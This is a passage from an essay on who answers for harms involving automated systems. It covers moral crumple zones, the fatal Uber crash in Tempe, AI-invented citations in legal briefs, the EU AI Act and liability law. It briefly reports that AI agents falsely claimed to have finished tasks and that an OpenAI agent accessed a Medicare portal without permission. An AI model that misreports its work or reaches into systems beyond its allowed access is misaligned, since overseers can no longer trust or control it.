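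- *Modifiability*: when she changes the agenda, the change must reach the software reliably and in time to affect what she checks next.

Baum and colleagues derive a feature of responsibility from each demand. If the agenda consists of reasons, others can ask her to justify it, so she is first answerable, and blameworthy only if her answer fails. If the people affected can compare the record with the agenda, she owes her answer to them in particular. If she can keep revising the agenda, she always has a chance to take precautions, so she must answer even for harm she could not have foreseen. Together these features make up strict moral answerability.

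The last inference is meant to address an objection from Shoemaker, who holds that a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did. The research leader had no opportunity to stop a disclosure that nobody could have predicted. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity to guard against such disclosures, and that this is enough.

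Each of the three inferences is weaker than it looks. An agenda made of reasons may show exactly what the research leader neglected, so it can help people blame her as easily as understand her. A record that she can read does not give a student the right to read it. Baum and colleagues accept that someone must also recognize the student's right to an answer, and that right comes from her role as his supervisor. As for modifiability, the lorry driver is strictly answerable without having any software to revise. If the research leader had bought a program she could not modify, she would surely still owe the student an answer, and she might also have to explain why she bought it.

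Strict answerability depends on her role and on Kiener's separate argument about the lorry driver, not on the design demands. The demands help her give a good answer. Without a usable record, she can apologize to the student for six weeks of declined meetings, but she cannot tell him why it happened.

Baum and colleagues do not think present systems fully meet the demands. They cite a study in which researchers tested working agents by attacking them and found eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. Baum and colleagues say people should wait before using a high-risk system if it cannot be overseen effectively until it meets the demands.

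### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

Baum and colleagues limit their account to cases where a single person is in charge, and say it would need more work to cover institutions. But people often question institutions. In October 2026, OpenAI had to answer to an Australian parliamentary hearing for its agent's access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and for the company's delay in giving notice of that access.

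The responsibility-gap argument has some force here, since perhaps nobody at OpenAI intended or could have predicted the agent's access. The company still owes an explanation, because it was in charge of the agent and was supposed to keep it out of other people's systems. Whether anyone there is to blame depends on what limits the staff had set, how well they had tested them and what warnings they had received.

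A late notice is different, because once staff knew about the access, they could choose whom to tell and when, and they could foresee that those responsible for the portal would want to know quickly. Some delay might be justified, for example if staff needed time to find out what had happened. But even if nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, that does not explain why they waited. Nor would a prompt notice have explained the access. If staff did not know about the access for a long time, the company has to explain why its monitoring missed it.

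### Gaps that might be welcome

The philosopher John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because responsibility can be a heavy burden and a machine can relieve people of it. He is thinking particularly of tragic choices, in which every option leaves someone with a serious complaint. Suppose two patients need a ventilator and their doctor has only one. She may choose as well as anyone could and still feel for years that she let a patient die. If a machine made the choice, she would be spared that feeling.

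The machine does relieve the doctor of the choice, but someone has to set how it chooses. If the hospital sets it to favor the patient who is likely to live longer, the hospital has decided against many older patients before meeting any of them. That may be easier than choosing between two people in the next room, but it doesn't excuse the hospital from explaining the decision to the dead patient's family. Danaher's argument is a good reason to spare the doctor the choice, and perhaps the blame that often follows it, but it does little to justify leaving the family with nobody to ask.

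### A right to a human decision

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that decision-makers sometimes owe it to people to bear the burden Danaher wants to lift. A judge has duties to the defendant, and a doctor has duties to her patients. Susienka thinks a judge who sends a man to prison for life should understand what the sentence means for him and endorse it as her own decision. A machine cannot do this, even if it always chooses the sentence a good judge would. It has no life that could go badly, so it cannot recognize the man's vulnerability as another human being can.

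She calls what is missing *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply as persons. She also objects that a machine judges people by statistics about others who resemble them in a few ways, such as where they live. And she thinks handing over these decisions harms the people who used to make them. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to one defendant after another may begin to doubt the law, while someone who only reads out a program's results has less to prompt that doubt.

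The point about statistics is weaker than the rest, because human judges and doctors rely on them too. A doctor usually recommends surgery because most similar patients did better with it. But she can ask her patient what he is afraid of, and whether something about his life makes him an exception.

A harder objection is that people also want decisions to be correct. A patient would presumably prefer a machine that finds his tumour to a caring doctor who misses it. He may not have to choose, because software can find the tumour and the doctor can then decide with him what to do about it. Susienka's argument is much weaker for reading a scan. It is strongest for decisions like a prison sentence, where no later test will show whether the answer was right and the defendant has to live with somebody's judgment.

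She allows exceptions, such as when the alternative to a machine's decision is a very long delay. A defendant whose country has a long history of biased courts may also prefer a machine, and she would not forbid him to choose one. She wants the public to discuss where the right to a human decision should apply, and suggests that it will probably cover decisions about liberty, health and relationships.

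One compromise is to let the machine recommend a decision and have a person approve or change it. Susienka doubts that this is enough, because people under pressure to follow the machine will rarely overrule it. A judge who had only 72 seconds for each case could sign every sentence without making up her own mind about any of them.

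## How blame falls on the person nearest the machine

If a judge signs a machine's proposed sentence after 72 seconds and it turns out to be badly wrong, people will probably blame her before they ask who gave her so little time. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares people in the judge's position to a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a crash and protects the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person working with an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology, because people go on thinking that it works and that the person was at fault.

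One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. The trouble had started with a clogged pipe that managers had known about for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming it mainly on "human error".

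Elish tells a similar story about Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose, stalling the aircraft. It hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough time and knowledge to recover. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems, and the manufacturer already knew about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors. She adds that under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, only the pilot is considered to have malfunctioned.

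Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the days after a well-publicized accident, before anyone has had time to investigate. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error, and the technicians had no way of knowing. By contrast, these accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish is writing about how the public sees blame, particularly in America, and leaves legal liability aside.

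### From a title to a fault

People who put an operator in a moral crumple zone infer that she was at fault from a *nominal* charge, which exists only in her job title or a handbook. Suppose the benefits agency's handbook describes the reviewer as "responsible for every decision", and a family loses its home after she approves a mistaken refusal of benefits. A newspaper quotes the handbook and blames her. Of the five premises that blame requires, the newspaper has shown only that the family came to harm. The handbook does not even show that she had charge of the outcome, since she could not control how many mistakes the program made. Nobody has asked whether a careful reviewer with 72 seconds would have caught this mistake.

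An operator can be at fault and still end up in a moral crumple zone. Elish says that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. People go wrong when they find one person's mistake and stop looking, as though no one else could share the blame.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental self-driving system was driving the car, a Volvo, and Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame.

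Vasquez's job was to watch the road and the system, with her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Uber banned its drivers from using phones, and True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* mentions a poster about the ban in the garage she drove out of that night. Her training had lasted at least three weeks and included practice with motorized dummies that stepped into the road. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

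Before she left the garage, she put her phone at the bottom of the centre console. Her account streamed a television show for the whole trip. Using video from a camera facing her, the NTSB calculated that she looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On her first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the crash later happened. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes.

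Vasquez looked down for the last time six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it, or half a second by the police estimate (Sperling, 2018, *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu*). She began to steer away a fiftieth of a second before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

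### What the car and the company did

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a marked crossing.

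The system did not calculate that the car was going to hit the pedestrian until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber did not want false alarms to make its cars brake violently, so it had programmed the system to wait one second before responding. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the system gave her no warning. After the wait, the system could not prevent the crash with the braking Uber allowed it, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. With a fifth of a second left before the impact, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

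The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

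Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Supervisors rarely watched the videos of their drivers, but in the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos before the crash. Uber had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Fortune (2018) describes a leaked email in which Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, warned senior managers days before the crash that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage".

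The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of drivers as contributing factors. It also criticized Uber for doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to watch a machine less carefully because it usually works. Other factors were Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where there was no crossing, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment.

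### The criminal case

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and returned the case. Fortune (2019) reports that she also wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

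In September 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* explains that the offence was an "undesignated" felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

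### What Vasquez had in charge

The car relied on its safety driver to brake in an emergency, so The Independent was wrong to call this the first fatal collision involving a "fully autonomous" car. Like other safety drivers, Vasquez was in charge of checking the system's driving and, during her shift, of that one car. She could not change the software, turn the Volvo's own braking back on or put a second person in the passenger seat.

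She was supposed to be watching the road before the alarm sounded, but some writers make her job sound impossible. Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, says that the system handed control to her at the last second. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. If her job had been only to wait for an alarm and then take over, nobody could have done it, because the alarm came far too late.

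The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. The car was in a bend when its sensors first detected her, and even an attentive driver might not have seen her then. But 3.9 seconds before the impact, it came out onto a straight, lit road with nothing blocking the view. A driver who braked as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time.

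All five premises therefore seem to be true of Vasquez. Her job was to keep watch, Herzberg died, and Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching. Looking at a phone fell well below the standard of care, and Vasquez could have left hers in her bag. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that she knew the rule about phones, so she cannot rely much on Rosen's doubts about blame for unwitting lapses.

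Automation complacency is a better defence, but only a partial one. The NTSB says that people are very poor at watching for failures in an automated system, and get worse when the system seldom fails. After 73 trips, most drivers would find it hard to concentrate. This would largely excuse a driver whose mind had wandered for a few seconds, but it is a weaker excuse for someone who had a show playing before she reached the public road.

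The case would be different if Vasquez really had been using the tablet. When Uber removed the second person, it left the driver with a task that sometimes required her to look away from the road. If Herzberg had stepped out while Vasquez was recording an event as Uber had told her to, blaming Vasquez would have been a clear example of what Elish describes. When Elish's article appeared, the NTSB had published only a preliminary report, and it still seemed possible that Vasquez had been looking at the tablet.

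### What belonged to Uber

Uber was in charge of the system and its drivers' working conditions. It knew that an experimental system would make mistakes, and it relied on one person to catch them. It had also caught some drivers using their phones. A company in that position cannot plan as if every driver will be attentive.

Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alerted that person when the driver looked away for several seconds. It kept the Volvo's braking on and allowed its own system to brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable. Perhaps Uber could not have made all these changes quickly, since solving the radar problem took some engineering, but it could have kept the second person and watched more of its own videos without new technology.

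Uber could still be morally to blame despite Polk's decision and the NTSB's ranking of causes. A company can be careless without committing a crime, and Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching or if the Volvo's automatic braking had been on. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch as the probable cause and treated the disabled braking as one of the added risks, much as people single out the gardener when a plant dies, though nobody else watered it either. The NTSB had reasons for this, but a newspaper reader could easily mistake "probable cause" for a finding of blame.

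So Vasquez was to blame for Herzberg's death, and she was also in a moral crumple zone. Several people's decisions had made the crash more likely, but prosecutors charged only her.

### Experiments on whom people blame

Avery tested whether people tend to blame the human in such cases. He asked people eligible for jury service to judge a crash in which a partly self-driving car had passed control to its driver, and a racially biased bail decision that an official had made with an algorithm's help. In both, participants assigned most of the fault to the human who had received control, even when she had so little chance of preventing the harm that she probably could not have met any reasonable standard. They were more likely to fault her than the machine, its developers or the company. When one human passed control to another, participants divided the fault equally.

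Avery calls this *fumble bias*. It appeared whether he asked about fault, blame, cause or legal liability. Participants also assigned more fault to those they saw as more capable of acting morally. This may explain why they blamed the driver more than the car, which is not a moral agent, but not why they let off the developers and managers, who are moral agents. Avery found that teaching people about handoffs might partly correct the bias, though he wants more research.

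Edmond Awad and colleagues reached a compatible result in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). They described cars with a main driver and a backup, either of which could be a human or a machine, and asked participants to allocate blame for a pedestrian's death. When only one driver had made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine had both made errors, as in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less.

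Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2021), Peng Liu and Yong Du report four experiments with 1,045 people in total. Participants judged a crash more harshly when the automated system caused it than when the human driver caused an equivalent one, and they blamed the system and its makers more.

These findings can be reconciled because the studies covered different situations. Liu and Du compared crashes caused by the system with crashes caused by the driver, whereas Avery studied drivers who had taken over from a machine and then failed to prevent the harm. People seem quite willing to blame a machine and its makers when only the machine has gone wrong, but they may focus less on the makers once they learn that a human had a last chance to step in, even a very poor one.

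A doctor who misses a diagnosis may also look worse if a machine caught it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 50 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, and about 73 per cent did when the AI had found it. The latter figure fell to about 49 per cent when the researchers also told people how often the AI's alarms were false. That information made much less difference in the cancer case.

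Some of the rise from 50 to 73 per cent is reasonable, because a warning from the AI gives a radiologist a reason to look again. But jurors hear only about the warning that turned out to be right. If half of the AI's warnings are false, a careful radiologist has to reject many of them, and nobody sues her over those. This form of hindsight bias also gives radiologists a reason to follow the AI against their own judgment, as two radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to do.

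All of these experiments used short, invented cases. A real jury hears evidence for days, and a good lawyer would make sure it heard about the disabled brakes.

### When the overseer did not look

The idea of a moral crumple zone can also be used to excuse too much. Nearly everyone who works with a complex machine has limited control over it, so nearly everyone could claim to be unfairly blamed when it fails. The Therac-25 technicians could not have known about the overdoses, and the operators at Three Mile Island studied their instruments but drew the wrong conclusion from misleading readings. Vasquez, by contrast, was not watching the road, although she had a clear view of it and a working brake.

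The same is true of reviewers. A benefits reviewer who misses a mistake on the last page of a file can fairly say she had too little time, but that doesn't excuse a reviewer who approved the file without opening it. The agency's faults may well have been bigger than hers, but they don't excuse her either, because the claimant was relying on her to open the file.

An employer's carelessness can make an overseer's work matter more. After Uber switched off the Volvo's automatic braking and removed the second person, Herzberg's safety depended mostly on whether one driver was watching. That made it worse for Uber to leave the driver unsupervised and worse for the driver to look away, at least if she understood how little the system would do. A driver who had never heard of the one-second wait might reasonably have expected the car to brake.

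A fair way to judge an overseer is to ask what a careful person would have noticed and done in the same seat, with the same information and after the same number of hours. Employers will be tempted to compare the overseer with someone whose attention never slips. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds assumes a driver who was attentive at that moment. It does not measure how long ordinary careful drivers can stay attentive on a route they have driven 73 times, though Uber could have found some evidence of that in its own videos.

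## How law divides the charge and the liability

Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide how long an ordinary safety driver can stay attentive. Lawmakers can sometimes make that question unnecessary by deciding in advance who must look after something and who must pay or face punishment if it goes wrong. They can put these burdens on different people, and they can make someone pay whether or not anyone was at fault.

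### The president and the mice

In April 1970 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to John Park, the president of Acme Markets, about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Acme was a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. Late in 1971, FDA inspectors found mouse droppings and a gnawed bale of Jello in Acme's Baltimore warehouse, and the FDA wrote to Park again. He consulted the company's legal vice president, who told him that the Baltimore manager was already looking into it. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents had still contaminated some of the food.

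The government prosecuted both Acme and Park. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, the jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. An appeals court overturned the convictions because the trial judge had not told the jury to look for any "wrongful action" by Park himself.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court voted six to three to restore an executive's convictions under the food law. Chief Justice Warren Burger's majority opinion held that prosecutors must prove that an executive's position gave him the authority to prevent a violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to. They do not have to prove that he knew about the violation or took part in it. An executive can defend himself with evidence that he was "powerless", and the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he wasn't. Burger wrote that the law requires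 great foresight and vigilance, but not what is "objectively impossible".

Park said he had relied on dependable subordinates. Burger replied that even if no president could fully control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to deal with elementary hygiene in 16 warehouses. The letter about Philadelphia had also warned Park that his system of delegation was failing, and mostly the same people were in charge of hygiene in Baltimore.

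The decision gives Goodin's account of seeing to it the force of criminal law. Park could delegate the work, but he still had to check whether it was going well and change something if it wasn't. The rule puts the burden on a person who can replace a manager or pay for better doors, rather than on whoever swept the warehouse. If the same rule applied to the benefits agency, the manager who doubled the reviewer's workload would have to answer for the extra errors. The reviewer could plead that she was powerless to find them in 36 seconds, but she could not use that defense for failing to open the file.

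The drawback is that a court may convict someone without clearly finding that he was at fault. Park agreed at his trial that he was responsible for "any result which occurs in our company", and probably meant only that he was in charge of it. The prosecutor then told the jury that Park was "the man responsible", which sounds much more like blame. The judge asked the jury whether Park had "a responsible relation to the situation" and declined to define the phrase. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented, thought the instruction amounted to telling jurors to find Park guilty if they found him guilty.

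Stewart accepted that an executive could be guilty without knowing about the mice, but he thought a conviction should require the jury to find at least negligence. The two judges disagreed less than their votes suggest, since Burger also wrote that a responsible relationship to a violation implies "some measure of blameworthiness". But if the offence involves blame, Stewart was right that the jury should have to find it. Park was fined only $250, but the same law allowed a year in prison for a first offence and three years for a second.

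### Whoever signs

Courts have recently applied a similar rule to lawyers. In July 2025 five lawyers put their names to two briefs in a patent case in Kansas. One of them had asked ChatGPT to find cases that supported his argument and, at one point, to play a judge and write the ruling he wanted. He did not check the results. The briefs cited a case that did not exist and quoted sentences that no court had written.

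In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), one of five lawyers had used ChatGPT without the other four knowing. Judge Julie Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five had broken Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, a lawyer who signs a court paper certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, and she cannot delegate this duty. Two of the senior lawyers had not read the briefs. They pointed out that their firm banned AI, but Robinson replied that they could have avoided the risk by not signing.

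She then set the penalties by each lawyer's share of the fault. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT had to pay $5,000 and lost his permission to appear in the case. The two who had read nothing had to pay $3,000 each, and the local lawyer, who had read the briefs but not checked the citations, $1,000. The most junior of the five had to pay nothing, because his superiors had asked him only for small corrections and had not expected him to question a colleague with thirty years' experience. Each of the five had the whole duty to check, but his penalty depended on how badly he had neglected it and how free he had been to do better.

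In *LNU v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court in California, dealt with a firm where law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the briefs and the lawyer who signed them did not normally check the citations. The court placed the breach at signing and filing, not during research or drafting. The breach is therefore the same whether a chatbot or a person invented a case. Nobody has to explain why the chatbot produced it, and a lawyer who has signed the brief cannot claim that there is a responsibility gap.

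Judges disagree about how much fault a penalty requires. Robinson asked only whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the briefs. The Tenth Circuit applied a different rule and asked whether a lawyer whose brief contained seven invented citations had been reckless, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports. A federal judge in New York held that she had to find bad faith because she was considering sanctions on her own initiative.

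The New York case also shows that a client can suffer for its lawyer's conduct. According to The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases cited in one of the lawyer's briefs did not exist, and he later filed two more papers with false citations. In February 2026 the judge gave judgment against his client without a trial, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported him. The client had trusted its lawyer to check his citations, much as the court had.

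It is fair to hold lawyers to their signatures because they can easily check a citation by looking up the case and reading it, and they can ask the court for more time if they need it. Robinson mentioned this when she penalized the lawyer who had used ChatGPT, whose mother and aunt were dying when he wrote the brief. A benefits reviewer cannot ask for more time, and a radiologist cannot look up the right answer to a scan. An employer who requires either of them to sign does not get the kind of check that a lawyer can reasonably promise by signing.

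Penalties have not stopped material invented by AI from appearing in court documents. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a database of these documents. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that he had collected 1,600 examples from 35 countries, 1,116 of them American. His count partly reflects how many lawyers now use chatbots, and nobody knows how many more would have filed unchecked briefs if courts had been lenient.

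### What an employer must provide

Rules about signatures leave it to the signer to make sure she can do the job. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts part of that burden on organisations. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits.

Under Article 14, the developer of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, remember that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

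Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its records for at least six months, and suspend its use and notify the authorities if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. Authorities can fine an organisation that breaks these rules up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. They consider whether it was negligent when setting the amount, but they do not have to show that anyone intended to break the law.

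So the overseer is in charge of the check, while the organisation is in charge of her working conditions and pays if it neglects them. This is close to the earlier account of a fair charge, but Article 26 does not mention time. The benefits agency might claim that it had trained its reviewer and given her the power to reject decisions, and that the law required nothing more. The best answer is that "support" includes enough time to open a file, but a court would have to agree. Article 26 also does not require employers to give overseers a safe way to report that their workload is too heavy.

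Fines go to the state, so a family that loses its home after a wrong refusal gets nothing from them. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to claim compensation from organisations that had used AI carelessly, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier. The National Law Review reports that it moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, and adds that some systems get a grace period. Until the duties apply, European reviewers have to rely mainly on their employers' good sense and on ordinary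 employment law.

### The user who is not driving

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* releases the *user-in-charge* of a self-driving car from most criminal liability for what the car does. The user-in-charge, a legal role the Act creates, is someone who sits where she could control an authorised self-driving car but is not controlling it while its self-driving feature is on. Under section 47, she commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If it runs a red light and kills a cyclist, nobody can convict her of careless driving.

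The name is misleading because she is not in charge of the driving. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that a company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives. If a vehicle can travel without anyone ready to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee it. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation. The cyclist's family can claim compensation from the car's insurer under a 2018 law without proving that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

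The immunity covers the use of lights and signals but not the condition or qualifications of the driver, so a user-in-charge who is drunk can still commit an offence. She also keeps the duties of a driver that have nothing to do with steering, such as having insurance. The most important exception concerns a *transition demand*, a warning from the car that she must take over within a set time. If she has not responded when the time runs out, she loses the immunity.

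If she does take over, the car may have left her in a bad position, for example above the speed limit on a bend. Section 47 still protects her from liability for the results of what the car did, as long as her own driving meets the standard of a careful and competent driver. Under section 51, she can also keep her immunity if she was relying on an authorisation that a regulator has since suspended or withdrawn.

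These rules fit the evidence about attention. The Act requires a user-in-charge to respond to a clear warning but does not punish her for missing a danger that the car also missed. This is fair only if the warning comes early enough, and the alarm in Uber's car in Tempe came too late. Vasquez would not have qualified for the immunity anyway, because she was supervising an experimental system that nobody had authorised to drive without her.

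Under the immunity, a user-in-charge who sees a child in the road and does nothing seems to commit no driving offence if the car has not asked her to take over. People would rightly condemn her, but Parliament presumably thought it better to let a few such people go unpunished than to leave every user unsure when she has to intervene. A grieving family may also find it hard to accept that the only penalty for a death is a fine for a company.

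The immunity did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

### A third of the bill

Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot in 2019 would not have counted as users-in-charge, because they had to watch the road the whole time. On 25 April that year, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car crossed an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

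Tesla had faced similar claims before and had usually blamed the driver. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this defense had sometimes worked, as in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so Tesla could not argue that they had caused the crash themselves. It still argued that McGee, not Autopilot, was to blame.

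In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent, The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) reports. It decided that the way Tesla had designed and introduced Autopilot had made it easier for drivers to stop paying attention. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as its share of their losses. Those losses must have come to about $129 million in total. Tesla also owed $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with both families.

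Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. It argued that the verdict contradicted Florida law and common sense, and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. In February 2026 Bloom refused, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla has said it will appeal. According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), the company also claims that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means three times Tesla's share of the compensation, Tesla would still owe about $170 million in total.

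After finding one person clearly at fault, the jury went on to ask who else was, which prosecutors did not do after the crash in Tempe. The figure of 33 per cent settles how much of the victims' losses Tesla must pay for. It is not a share of a fixed amount of blame, since Tesla could be gravely to blame without McGee being any less so. The punitive damages are the jury's judgment on how badly the company behaved.

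Dividing the damages this way has drawbacks for victims. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, so a person hurt mostly by a driver with no money may never recover most of her losses. She also has to prove, against expert lawyers, that the company was at fault or its product defective. In this case the verdict came more than six years after the crash. Companies also get little guidance from the result, since another jury might have chosen 10 per cent or 60.

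### Paying for a defect

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), requires manufacturers to pay for harm caused by defective products regardless of fault. The new version covers AI and other software, as the legal blog Inside Privacy explains. If a defective car and a careless driver together injure a bystander, the manufacturer owes her the full amount, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the driver afterwards. But if the bystander's own carelessness contributed to her injury, a court can reduce her compensation.

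A manufacturer therefore has to pay even if it tested its software as well as anyone could. The moral case for this is the same as for making the contractor Ed pay for his late dormitory. A manufacturer can also spread the cost over thousands of customers, which an injured pedestrian cannot.

She still has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. This can be very hard with software that even its makers do not fully understand. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes two ways a court can help. It can order a company to hand over evidence, and in some circumstances it can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, unless the company proves otherwise.

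Fault also has a small role. In most countries a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence resembles Lord Denning's refusal to judge a 1947 accident by what was known in 1954, but it is harder to prove, because it depends on what anyone could have known, not on what a careful company would have known.

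The directive covers death, injury, recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The woman whose housing benefit the program wrongly refused could not claim her missing rent money under the directive, although she might have a claim under some other national law.

Member states have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Hungary finished in December 2025 and Lithuania and Croatia in the summer of 2026. Twelve other countries, including Germany and Italy, had prepared drafts. Baird (2026) gave the same count in September. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot sue a company on the directive alone and has to use the older national rules.

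### Owning up and taking care

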